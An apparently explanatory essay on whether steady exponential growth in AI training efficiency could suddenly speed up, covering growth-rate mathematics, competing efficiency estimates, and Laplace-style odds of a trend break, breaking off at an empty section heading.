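# Whether steady exponential growth in AI efficiency can suddenly speed up

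## What is growing, and what would count as a break

Training efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train an AI model to a given level of performance. It has risen steeply since the early 2010s. OpenAI calculated in 2020 that matching AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, puts the improvement for language models at several-fold a year, with very wide error margins. On a logarithmic chart, the improvement looks roughly like a straight line. Researchers disagree about whether the line will stay straight, largely because AI systems now do a growing share of the research that improves efficiency.

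### Training efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a developer needs 900 units of compute to train a model that scores 70% on a fixed test. With better algorithms and cleaner data, the same score takes 300 units a year later and 100 the year after that. Training efficiency is the inverse of the compute required, so it triples each year. Many researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, although Ho suspects that most of the gain comes from better data.

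Developers usually use the saving to train a stronger model. A developer who still uses 900 units of compute in the third year gets a model that would have needed 8,100 units with first-year methods. That figure, training compute multiplied by training efficiency, is the effective compute. OpenAI compares the adjustment to correcting for inflation, because a unit of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, much as a dollar buys different amounts in different years.

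The multiplication assumes that a better method cuts compute by the same factor at every scale, which is not always true. Ho cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When savings grow with scale like this, a developer who only uses more compute will show an efficiency gain without discovering anything new.

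An efficiency gain from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not by itself bring new ones within reach. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT had already been trained. Conversely, a series of efficiency measurements leaves out the breakthrough that made its chosen level of capability attainable, because the series starts only when some model first reaches that level.

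### Growth rates and doubling times

On an ordinary chart the sequence 1, 3, 9, 27 bends upward ever more steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the same numbers lie on a straight line. The natural logarithms of 900, 300 and 100 are 6.80, 5.70 and 4.61, so the compute requirement falls by the same step of 1.10 each year. In symbols, if efficiency E starts at E₀ and grows exponentially,

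E(t) = E₀ · e^(gt), and therefore ln E(t) = ln E₀ + gt.

The slope g is the growth rate. Growth by a factor of F per year means g = ln F, and the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g years. The first three rows below use doubling times that OpenAI gives for other technologies.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth rate per year | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar energy | 6 years | 0.12 | 1.12 |
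| Transistor density | 2 years | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| DNA sequencing | 10 months | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| Efficiency in the 900–300–100 example | 7.6 months | 1.10 | 3 |
| A quantity that grows tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 2.30 | 10 |

Authors quote efficiency trends in all of these units, which can make similar estimates look different. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates: a halving of required compute every 8 months, a gain of about 4× a year and a gain of about 3× a year. As halving times, they are 8, 6 and 7½ months.

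A trend grows "twice as fast" when its slope on a logarithmic scale doubles. This squares the yearly factor, so a trend of 3× a year becomes 9×, not 6×. *METR Time Horizons* gives an example from another measure of AI progress, where the doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 and the yearly factor rose from a little over 3 to about 10.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If training compute grows fivefold a year (a continuous rate of 1.61) and efficiency threefold (1.10), effective compute grows fifteenfold (2.71). To double that combined rate while compute keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency would have to grow at 3.81, about three and a half times its old rate. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this multiple at perhaps 2.5 to 3, which would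 follow if compute supplied between a third and a half of the original growth.

### Years of trend progress

The significance of a hundredfold gain depends on how fast the quantity was already growing. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, therefore measures a break from the trend by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a 2007 jump in computer chess equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress.

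For an exponential trend the conversion is short. If efficiency stands at M times the level the trend would have given, the gain is worth

years of trend progress = ln M / g.

If efficiency grows 3× a year, a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress and a hundredfold gain equals 4.2 years. If it grows 10× a year, the same gains equal one year and two years.

M has to be the gain beyond the existing trend, so its size depends on what that trend is taken to be. OpenAI found that the Transformer surpassed a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. If efficiency had been tripling every year, it would have risen 27-fold over those three years anyway. The excess is then 2.3-fold, worth about nine months of progress at that rate. The AlexNet figures imply a much slower trend, with a growth rate of about 0.54 per year. At that rate efficiency would have risen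 only 5-fold, so the excess is twelvefold and the same advance is worth 4.6 years.

### Four shapes of break

A break is a departure from the past exponential trend, whether sudden or gradual, lasting or temporary. AI Impacts points out that a feedback loop could look much like a discontinuity from outside, though it would not strictly be one, since each step would be only a little faster than the last.

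In the examples below, efficiency triples each year until a break after year 1. Without the break, efficiency would be 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 in years 0 through 5.

A one-time jump in level means that efficiency suddenly rises by some factor, then resumes growing at its old pace. Here, a discovery multiplies efficiency by an extra factor of 9 during the second year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
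|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 3 | 81 | 243 | 729 | 2,187 |
| Factor over previous year | – | 3 | 27 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Years ahead of trend | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On a logarithmic chart, the line jumps and then continues at its old slope. One very good idea could cause this without any change in how research works.

A temporary speed-up can produce the same ninefold gain in stages, for instance because developers take a few years to fully adopt a new method.

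| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 3 | 13.5 | 162 | 729 | 2,187 |
| Factor over previous year | – | 3 | 4.5 | 12 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Years ahead of trend | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |

By year 4, efficiency is the same as it would have been after the jump. Both cases are a one-time gain, an extra multiplication that phases in along an S-shaped curve and then stops. The jump phases in very quickly. But an observer in year 3 has just seen the yearly factor rise from 3 to 4.5 to 12, and can't tell from those numbers that growth is about to fall back.

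With a permanently faster exponential, the growth rate moves to a new value and stays there. In this example it doubles.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 3 | 27 | 243 | 2,187 | 19,683 |
| Factor over previous year | – | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Years ahead of trend | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The lead over the old trend now widens by a year every year, which requires a lasting cause. Cotra explains that this is demanding because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one takes more work to find. Unless compute also grows faster, the boost to researchers' productivity has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

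In super-exponential growth the rate never settles. Below, it rises each year by half of its original value.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 3 | 15.6 | 140 | 2,187 | 59,049 |
| Factor over previous year | – | 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 15.6 | 27 |
| Years ahead of trend | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |

This curve and the permanently faster exponential are equal in year 4. A year later they differ by a factor of three, and the gap keeps widening.

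Efficiency in this last table is finite at every date, but in the extreme case, singular growth, it would become infinite by a specific date. If the first tripling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many triplings fit into two years. No real quantity can do this, so a singular curve is best read as a forecast of very fast growth up to some limit that the model leaves out.

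A series of one-time gains can look like acceleration over one period and like steady exponential growth over another. Bengio and colleagues cite DNA sequencing as an example of super-exponential improvement between 2000 and 2020, which they attribute to new sequencing methods, while OpenAI's comparison gives it a single doubling time of ten months.

### Why forecasters disagree

The simplest forecast is that the trend will continue. Efficiency has kept rising through changes of architecture, data and training method, so even an important new discovery may be just another of the advances that make up the trend. Some feedback has also been present throughout. OpenAI noted in 2020 that efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments for the same money, which speeds up later research. AI Impacts adds that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough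 to dominate, and that single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress are rare in any technology. Still, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that were each worth more than a century of progress at previous rates.

Those who expect a break reply that people did nearly all of the research behind the past trend, and that this is ceasing to be true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. It also describes a path towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, but says this has not happened and is not inevitable. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%.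 Code is an input to research, so shipping eight times as much of it need not make progress eight times as fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides more direct evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By Cotra's account of the assessment, capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

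### Efficiency, benchmark scores and time horizons

The doubling at Anthropic is in a capability score, not in training efficiency. The score is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Another common measure of capability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, such as 50%.

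A capability score can start rising faster while training efficiency keeps improving at its old rate, because developers have started to spend more on training or because models use more compute when they answer. Efficiency can also jump without raising the best score, as when distillation reproduces an existing capability with less compute. The scale matters too, because a percentage score on one test has to flatten as it nears 100, however fast research advances.

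Capability measures also sometimes differ on whether and when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October of that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures, all three weighted towards programming and mathematics. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which is based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, but only about a year of its data came from before the suspected break. Time horizons also vary by type of task. METR (2026) found fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by sight.

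## Measuring the efficiency trend

Researchers measure training efficiency in two main ways. They can take an old result and train newer designs until they match it, counting the operations each design needs. Or they can gather published results for many models and fit an equation that separates the effect of bigger models and datasets from the effect of the date. Retraining gives a clean comparison on one narrow task. Fitting an equation covers many more models, but the result depends on the form of the equation.

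### Retraining to an old result

The 44-fold saving on AlexNet comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much compute later image-recognition networks, mostly from open-source code, needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The compute needed halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency grew about 1.7× a year.

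Hernandez and Brown report that most researchers found the gains surprisingly high and regular. The results that OpenAI published with dates look less regular. The last column below shows each step as a yearly factor.

| Network | Date | Gain over AlexNet | Yearly factor since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | – |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 1.4 |
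| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21 | about 20 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 44 | 1.9 |

On a logarithmic scale, a straight line from the first entry to the last passes through 14 in April 2017. Just before MobileNet appeared that month, the best entry was still GoogLeNet at 4.3, a little over two years behind the line. Eleven weeks later, ShuffleNet was half a year ahead of the line. Gaps in the record may explain part of this, since OpenAI expected to have missed some efficient models and asked readers to submit them. Even so, a steady average over seven years is compatible with long pauses and sudden jumps.

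The total also depends on the starting point. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through their training images, the same calculation would have given a 30-fold gain. The figures vary even more over short periods. OpenAI surpassed its Dota 2 system three months later with a fifth of the compute, a rate that would give a 625-fold gain over a year.

### Fitting an equation with a time term

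For language models, the standard historical estimate is about 3× a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), who collected over 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's size and training data to its loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. In a simplified form that leaves out the unavoidable part of the loss,

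L = A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants to estimate. The researchers then let both inputs become more effective over time:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The equation predicts a lower loss for a later model with the same N and D, and the size of the improvement determines a and b. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so training efficiency grows at a rate of a + b. Across many versions of the equation, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months.

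Because a and b are constants, the equation can only describe steady exponential growth. Fitting it gives an estimate of the average slope, but a good fit is only weak evidence that the slope stayed the same. If efficiency were flat for four years, jumped a hundredfold overnight and then stayed flat for another four, a straight line fitted to its logarithm would still account for 75% of the variation. The fitted growth rate would be 0.86, or 2.4× a year, which doesn't show that all the progress came overnight.

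The real fit gives even less information about smoothness, because differences in model size and data also explain much of the variation in loss. The preferred version had an R² of about 0.91 on held-out results, meaning it explained about 91% of their variation. Versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time scored between 0.88 and 0.91, so the data could barely distinguish between quite different accounts of how algorithms improved.

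Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the trend by allowing one growth rate before a chosen year and another after it, using cut-offs from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cut-off, usually only slightly, but much faster after the 2017 one. The Transformer was introduced that year, though the test cannot identify a cause. The researchers saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and warned that the test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one.

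The estimated rate may also be biased, because a developer's choice of dataset size may be correlated with the quality of its algorithms, which the equation treats as equal for everyone at a given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can distort the estimate. It compares the fitted effect of data with results from experiments that hold algorithms fixed, and tentatively concludes that the rate is overstated about ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole growth rate, 3× a year would shrink to about 13% a year. This is a rough calculation and an extreme case, but it shows how much the estimate depends on one poorly measured exponent. Whitfill and two co-authors also estimated the rate in 2025 at 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

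The other problem is that the estimate relies on extrapolation. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain when compounded from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in the dataset, because few early researchers trained language models with enough compute to make such a comparison possible.

The two methods can be roughly compared in image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used the statistical approach and found that efficiency doubled about every 9 months, while retraining gave a doubling time of 16 months. These equal yearly gains of 2.5× and 1.7×. The choice of method can therefore raise the estimated exponential growth rate by more than three quarters.

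### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular innovations. They began with ablations, which remove one component of a model and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Most components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold at small scale. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, so multiplying published improvements together can badly overstate their joint effect.

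They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, which is the growing advantage Ho cites. In the current version of the paper, the advantage is 7.9-fold for an easy loss target and 29-fold for a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute of notable models in 2017 gave an advantage of about 77-fold.

The second innovation whose value grew with scale was a better way to divide compute between model size and data. Advice from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, favoured large models trained on too little data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase model size and data together. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs and more in large ones.

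At 2023 levels of compute, the extrapolated gain since the LSTM is

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

On a logarithmic scale, the first two innovations account for 88% of the total. An earlier version of the analysis extended to the compute frontier of 2025. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed less than 10% at that frontier.

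An efficiency growth rate is meaningless without a stated baseline algorithm, because different baselines give different but equally correct rates. If developers kept the same design for years, a Transformer with a mixture of experts (which uses only part of the network for each piece of text), and only increased compute, by about fourfold a year, their measured efficiency would grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because larger models exploit the Transformer's advantage more fully. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, their efficiency would stay at 2×, so the growth rate would be zero.

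It also offers an explanation for why the line looks straight. Compute budgets have grown fairly steadily, so an innovation that works better at larger scales makes measured efficiency grow steadily too. The discoveries themselves could still be rare and irregular. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was "more punctuated" than a smooth exponential suggests.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses figures from the earlier version to separate the two effects. Along the actual compute frontier, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

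The extrapolation is the weak part of the study. The largest models in its experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho objects that the study extrapolates its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study's sensitivity analysis supports his concern. If the gap between the two scaling exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves stay fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The study also left out post-training and did no experiments on data. The experiments directly support its central claim that some gains grow with scale, but not the exact 88% figure.

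### Estimates from recent models

The 3× estimate covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2023, developers have improved models a great deal through post-training, further training that may, for example, reward correct solutions to problems. Loss on a fixed text reflects little of this improvement, so newer estimates use benchmark scores.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also with Ho as first author, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its main method estimates that efficiency grows 6× a year. As a check, the researchers looked for individual models that matched an earlier model's score with less compute. Those comparisons gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and the researchers considered them unreliable.

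In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mainly measured the trend by directly comparing the training compute that different models needed to reach the same score. He used models released between 2023 and 2025 and a score that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, he picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median slope was a 16× reduction in compute per year, and an average weighted by his confidence in each level gave nearly 60×.

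He calls this catch-up progress, because it measures how quickly later developers can reproduce an existing capability. They can learn from the outputs of the model they are trying to match, and they already know that the goal is possible. Progress at the frontier, where no model has yet reached the goal, could be slower. In one of his examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a 40× reduction in training compute per year, but it is weak evidence of how soon anyone could have trained a better model than the best of the day.

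The trend lines for individual score levels vary widely, with one giving 2× a year and another 30,000×. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already more efficient when Grok 3 came out, and Scher acknowledges that nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week.

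A critic argued that Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1-405B, were largely responsible for the results. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× while the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other objections are harder to rebut, including that newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks and that the method does not count the extra compute reasoning models use when they answer. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

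Ho's essay for Epoch AI (2026) reviews these estimates and settles on about 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He gives more weight to different approaches all showing several-fold growth than to any single number. In one case, the open model gpt-oss-20b scored much higher than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with the same amount of training compute, which implies growth of 2–5× a year.

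Ho's own best guess of 10× a year implies that DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, is about a million times more efficient. This puzzles him because the two designs do not look that different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains explain much of the difference, but isn't sure they are enough.

### Better data

The case for data as the main driver comes largely from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have moved from raw web text towards carefully filtered and artificially generated text, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. Millidge adds that new architectures and training methods had begun to matter more by 2025, after several years of developers mostly training larger models on more data.

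In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han tested this by training models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data alone reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe alone reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Here too, the combined gain was about a third of the product of the separate savings, which is 44-fold.

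The result is well below 3× a year, and Patel and Han give several reasons why it may be too low for frontier models. Their models were small, so gains that appear only at scale were mostly absent. They used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces) throughout and did not test synthetic data. On the other hand, careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which can also learn from lower-quality text. Most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much selection alone can improve the data.

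### The argument that the exponential is overstated

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes accepts that models have become much cheaper to train but doubts that steady improvement in algorithms is the reason. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have produced less than a 10-fold efficiency gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He thinks the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of counting the Transformer's growing advantage as new progress.

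Byrnes also questions an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4× a year, which he suspects involves double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and communication between them cuts the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. Their work is valuable, but anyone who counts it as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain and also counts all the new chips is counting the same improvement twice. Such optimisations are also limited, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.

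Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that Amodei was estimating the current rate, not claiming 4× for every year since 2018. Another listed 15 methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a training method called Muon that may alone roughly double efficiency. One of the study's authors replied that they aimed to explain progress only up to 2023, and that many of these methods came later. The second reader also showed that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on one benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, without any obvious algorithmic reason. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had used about 20 times more text from books, so data could explain the difference.

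Another reply defended the statistical method. After 2018, the dataset contains models of different sizes from different years. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the equation should in principle show no progress. In practice, compute and date are so closely correlated that the estimate is very noisy.

Byrnes agrees that later models are far better for the same training compute, and that both data and algorithms contributed, so the disagreement is mainly about causes. His objection matters most for projecting the rate forward, because a trend that came from two large innovations and cleaner data might not continue the way one that came from a long series of small discoveries would.

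### A check with GPT-2

Byrnes tests his account on GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. By early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train nanochat, a small open-source model, to the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The cost fell about 590-fold in seven years. The yearly factor is

590^(1/7) ≈ 2.5,

which is a growth rate of 0.91 and a halving time of about 9 months.

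This looks like a confirmation of the 3× estimate, but it measures dollars, not operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough breakdown of the saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 5 (better algorithms) × 8 (better data) = 600.

Removing the hardware gains leaves a 100-fold improvement, or 1.9× a year. The optimisations mostly help chips work faster without reducing the number of operations, and removing them too leaves 40-fold, or 1.7× a year. These figures are imprecise because the breakdown is Byrnes's guess, but they are close to what Patel and Han found by retraining models of a similar era. The comparison misses the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. It also misses most gains that appear only in very large training runs, because matching GPT-2 takes little compute by current standards.

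### A range for forecasting

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

| Source | What it measures | Factor per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small language models, retrained | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, retrained | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, fitted equation | 2.8 | 1.0 |
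| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, fitted equation | 6 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | 10 | 2.3 |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models | 16–60 | 2.8–4.1 |

A reasonable working range for language models is 2× to 10× a year, or a growth rate of about 0.7 to 2.3. Values near 3× fit the pre-training record up to 2023, and the upper end fits recent progress that includes post-training. The controlled experiments at fixed, small scale support values below 2×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates to get 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. However, its main source measures the compute needed to run a model, which can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train it.

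Whichever figure a forecaster starts with, any later figure must use the same measure. A rise from 2.8× in the years to 2023 to Scher's 16× afterwards would look like a 2.7-fold increase in the exponential growth rate. Some of that increase may be real, but the later figure also includes post-training and measures catch-up, so comparing the two cannot establish a break in the trend.

Large departures from a steady rate, including sudden advances, could also go unnoticed in the record. The interval around the 8-month estimate is 2 to 22 months, an elevenfold range in growth rates, so the rate could easily have doubled for a few years without anyone noticing. At the average rate that Ho and colleagues found, the Transformer's estimated 77-fold advantage in 2017 equaled about four years of progress, yet forecasters routinely describe the trend that includes it with a single number.

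## What a long steady record says about the odds of a break

Training efficiency kept improving while developers replaced the LSTM with the Transformer, changed how they divided compute between model size and data, cleaned up their datasets and added post-training. The leading teams and the chips also changed over those years. None of these changes clearly broke the trend, though someone looking ahead from 2015 might have expected any one of them to. This is the best reason to expect no break next year. The trend has stayed steady through many new methods and research tools, so another one is weak evidence that next year will be different.

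The argument depends on the trend having been steady, though not on knowing why. The record is too noisy to establish whether it has been. The calculations below assume it has, setting aside the recent signs of acceleration, and estimate how much that steadiness would change the odds we should give to a break.

### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. His rule of succession gives a 1/(N + 2) chance that it will not rise. Forecasters apply the same rule to trends, counting years instead of days.

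The rule rests on two assumptions, which the essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* spells out. Every year has the same chance p of a break, and before seeing any data the forecaster considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. A run of N years without a break has probability (1 − p)^N, so high values of p become less believable as the run gets longer. The average of p, weighted in this way, is

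∫ p(1 − p)^N dp / ∫ (1 − p)^N dp = 1 / (N + 2), where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Suppose efficiency has grown steadily for 12 years, roughly the span of the language-model data that Ho and colleagues used. The chance of a break in the next year is then 1/14, or about 7%. If that year passes quietly, the chance for the following year falls to 1/15, and then to 1/16. The trend survives all three years with probability

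13/14 × 14/15 × 15/16 = 13/16,

which leaves a 3/16 chance, about 19%, of a break within three years.

These figures cover breaks in either direction. If speed-ups and slowdowns were equally likely, the chance of an upward break would be about 3.6% in the next year and 9% within three years. The rule also doesn't distinguish between kinds of break, so a one-time gain that fades within two years counts the same as the start of super-exponential growth.

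The result depends slightly on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 11/21. The two calculations start from different assumptions. Before any data, the first gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 and the second only 1/11. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that gives the same answer in any unit. After T years without a break, the chance of another t years without one is

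1 / (1 + t/T).

For T = 12, the chance of a break is 1/13 in the next year and 1/5 within three.

This formula also expresses the rule that a trend's age predicts its remaining life. If we observe a trend at a random point in its life, the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that is T years old will end within the next t years only if that fraction is more than T/(T + t), which has probability t/(T + t). This probability is one half when t = T, so the median remaining life equals the trend's current age.

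A more serious problem is that Laplace's rule gives any event a 50% chance of happening in the first year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that it would have given even odds of a nuclear war in 1950 and of the Gherkin, a London office tower, collapsing in its first year. The essay's remedy is to change the formula to

1 / (N + M + 2),

and to choose M so that the chance at N = 0 is reasonable, ideally by looking at how often similar events have happened. If a forecaster in year 0 would have put the chance of a break at 5%, then M is 18, and after 12 steady years the chance is down to 1/32.

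The estimated chance of a break is higher if the record already contains one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the Transformer was worth about four years of average progress in 2017. If that counts as a break, the record has one in 12 years, and Laplace's rule gives a 2/14 chance of another in the next year.

| Assumption | Break in the next year | Break within three years | Even odds of a break after |
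|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 12 steady years | 7.1% | 19% | 13 years |
| The same, counted in months | 7.6% | 20% | 12 years |
| Age predicts remaining life | 7.7% | 20% | 12 years |
| 5% chance in the first year | 3.1% | 9% | 31 years |
| One break already, in 2017 | 14% | 35% | 5 years |

The choice of unit hardly matters. The starting assumption and the definition of a break change the answer more than fourfold.

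### Using a trend's age against forecasts of a slowdown

The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, uses this reasoning against people who keep predicting that AI progress is about to level off. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve, but he objects to assuming that this will happen just when someone is making a forecast. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level out, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's time-horizon data and predicted a slowdown, and the next model released did not fit the forecast.

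Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. If we knew nothing else about it, our best guess would be that it will last about seven more years, and the chance of it ending within two years would be 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. He argues that anyone confident of an earlier end should either offer a model of what drives AI progress or explain why they reject this default.

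His examples can't show how often forecasts of a slowdown fail, because he picked them as notable failures. He also gives an example of a trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because ramjets had reached their limit and nobody wanted to pay for a successor.

The formula estimates the time until the trend changes shape, whether by speeding up or slowing down. It is therefore as much an argument against confidently predicting an imminent acceleration as an imminent slowdown. Alexander also limits it to processes that nobody understands. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it should forecast the epidemic from those facts and ignore how long the outbreak has lasted.

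### Sudden jumps in other technologies

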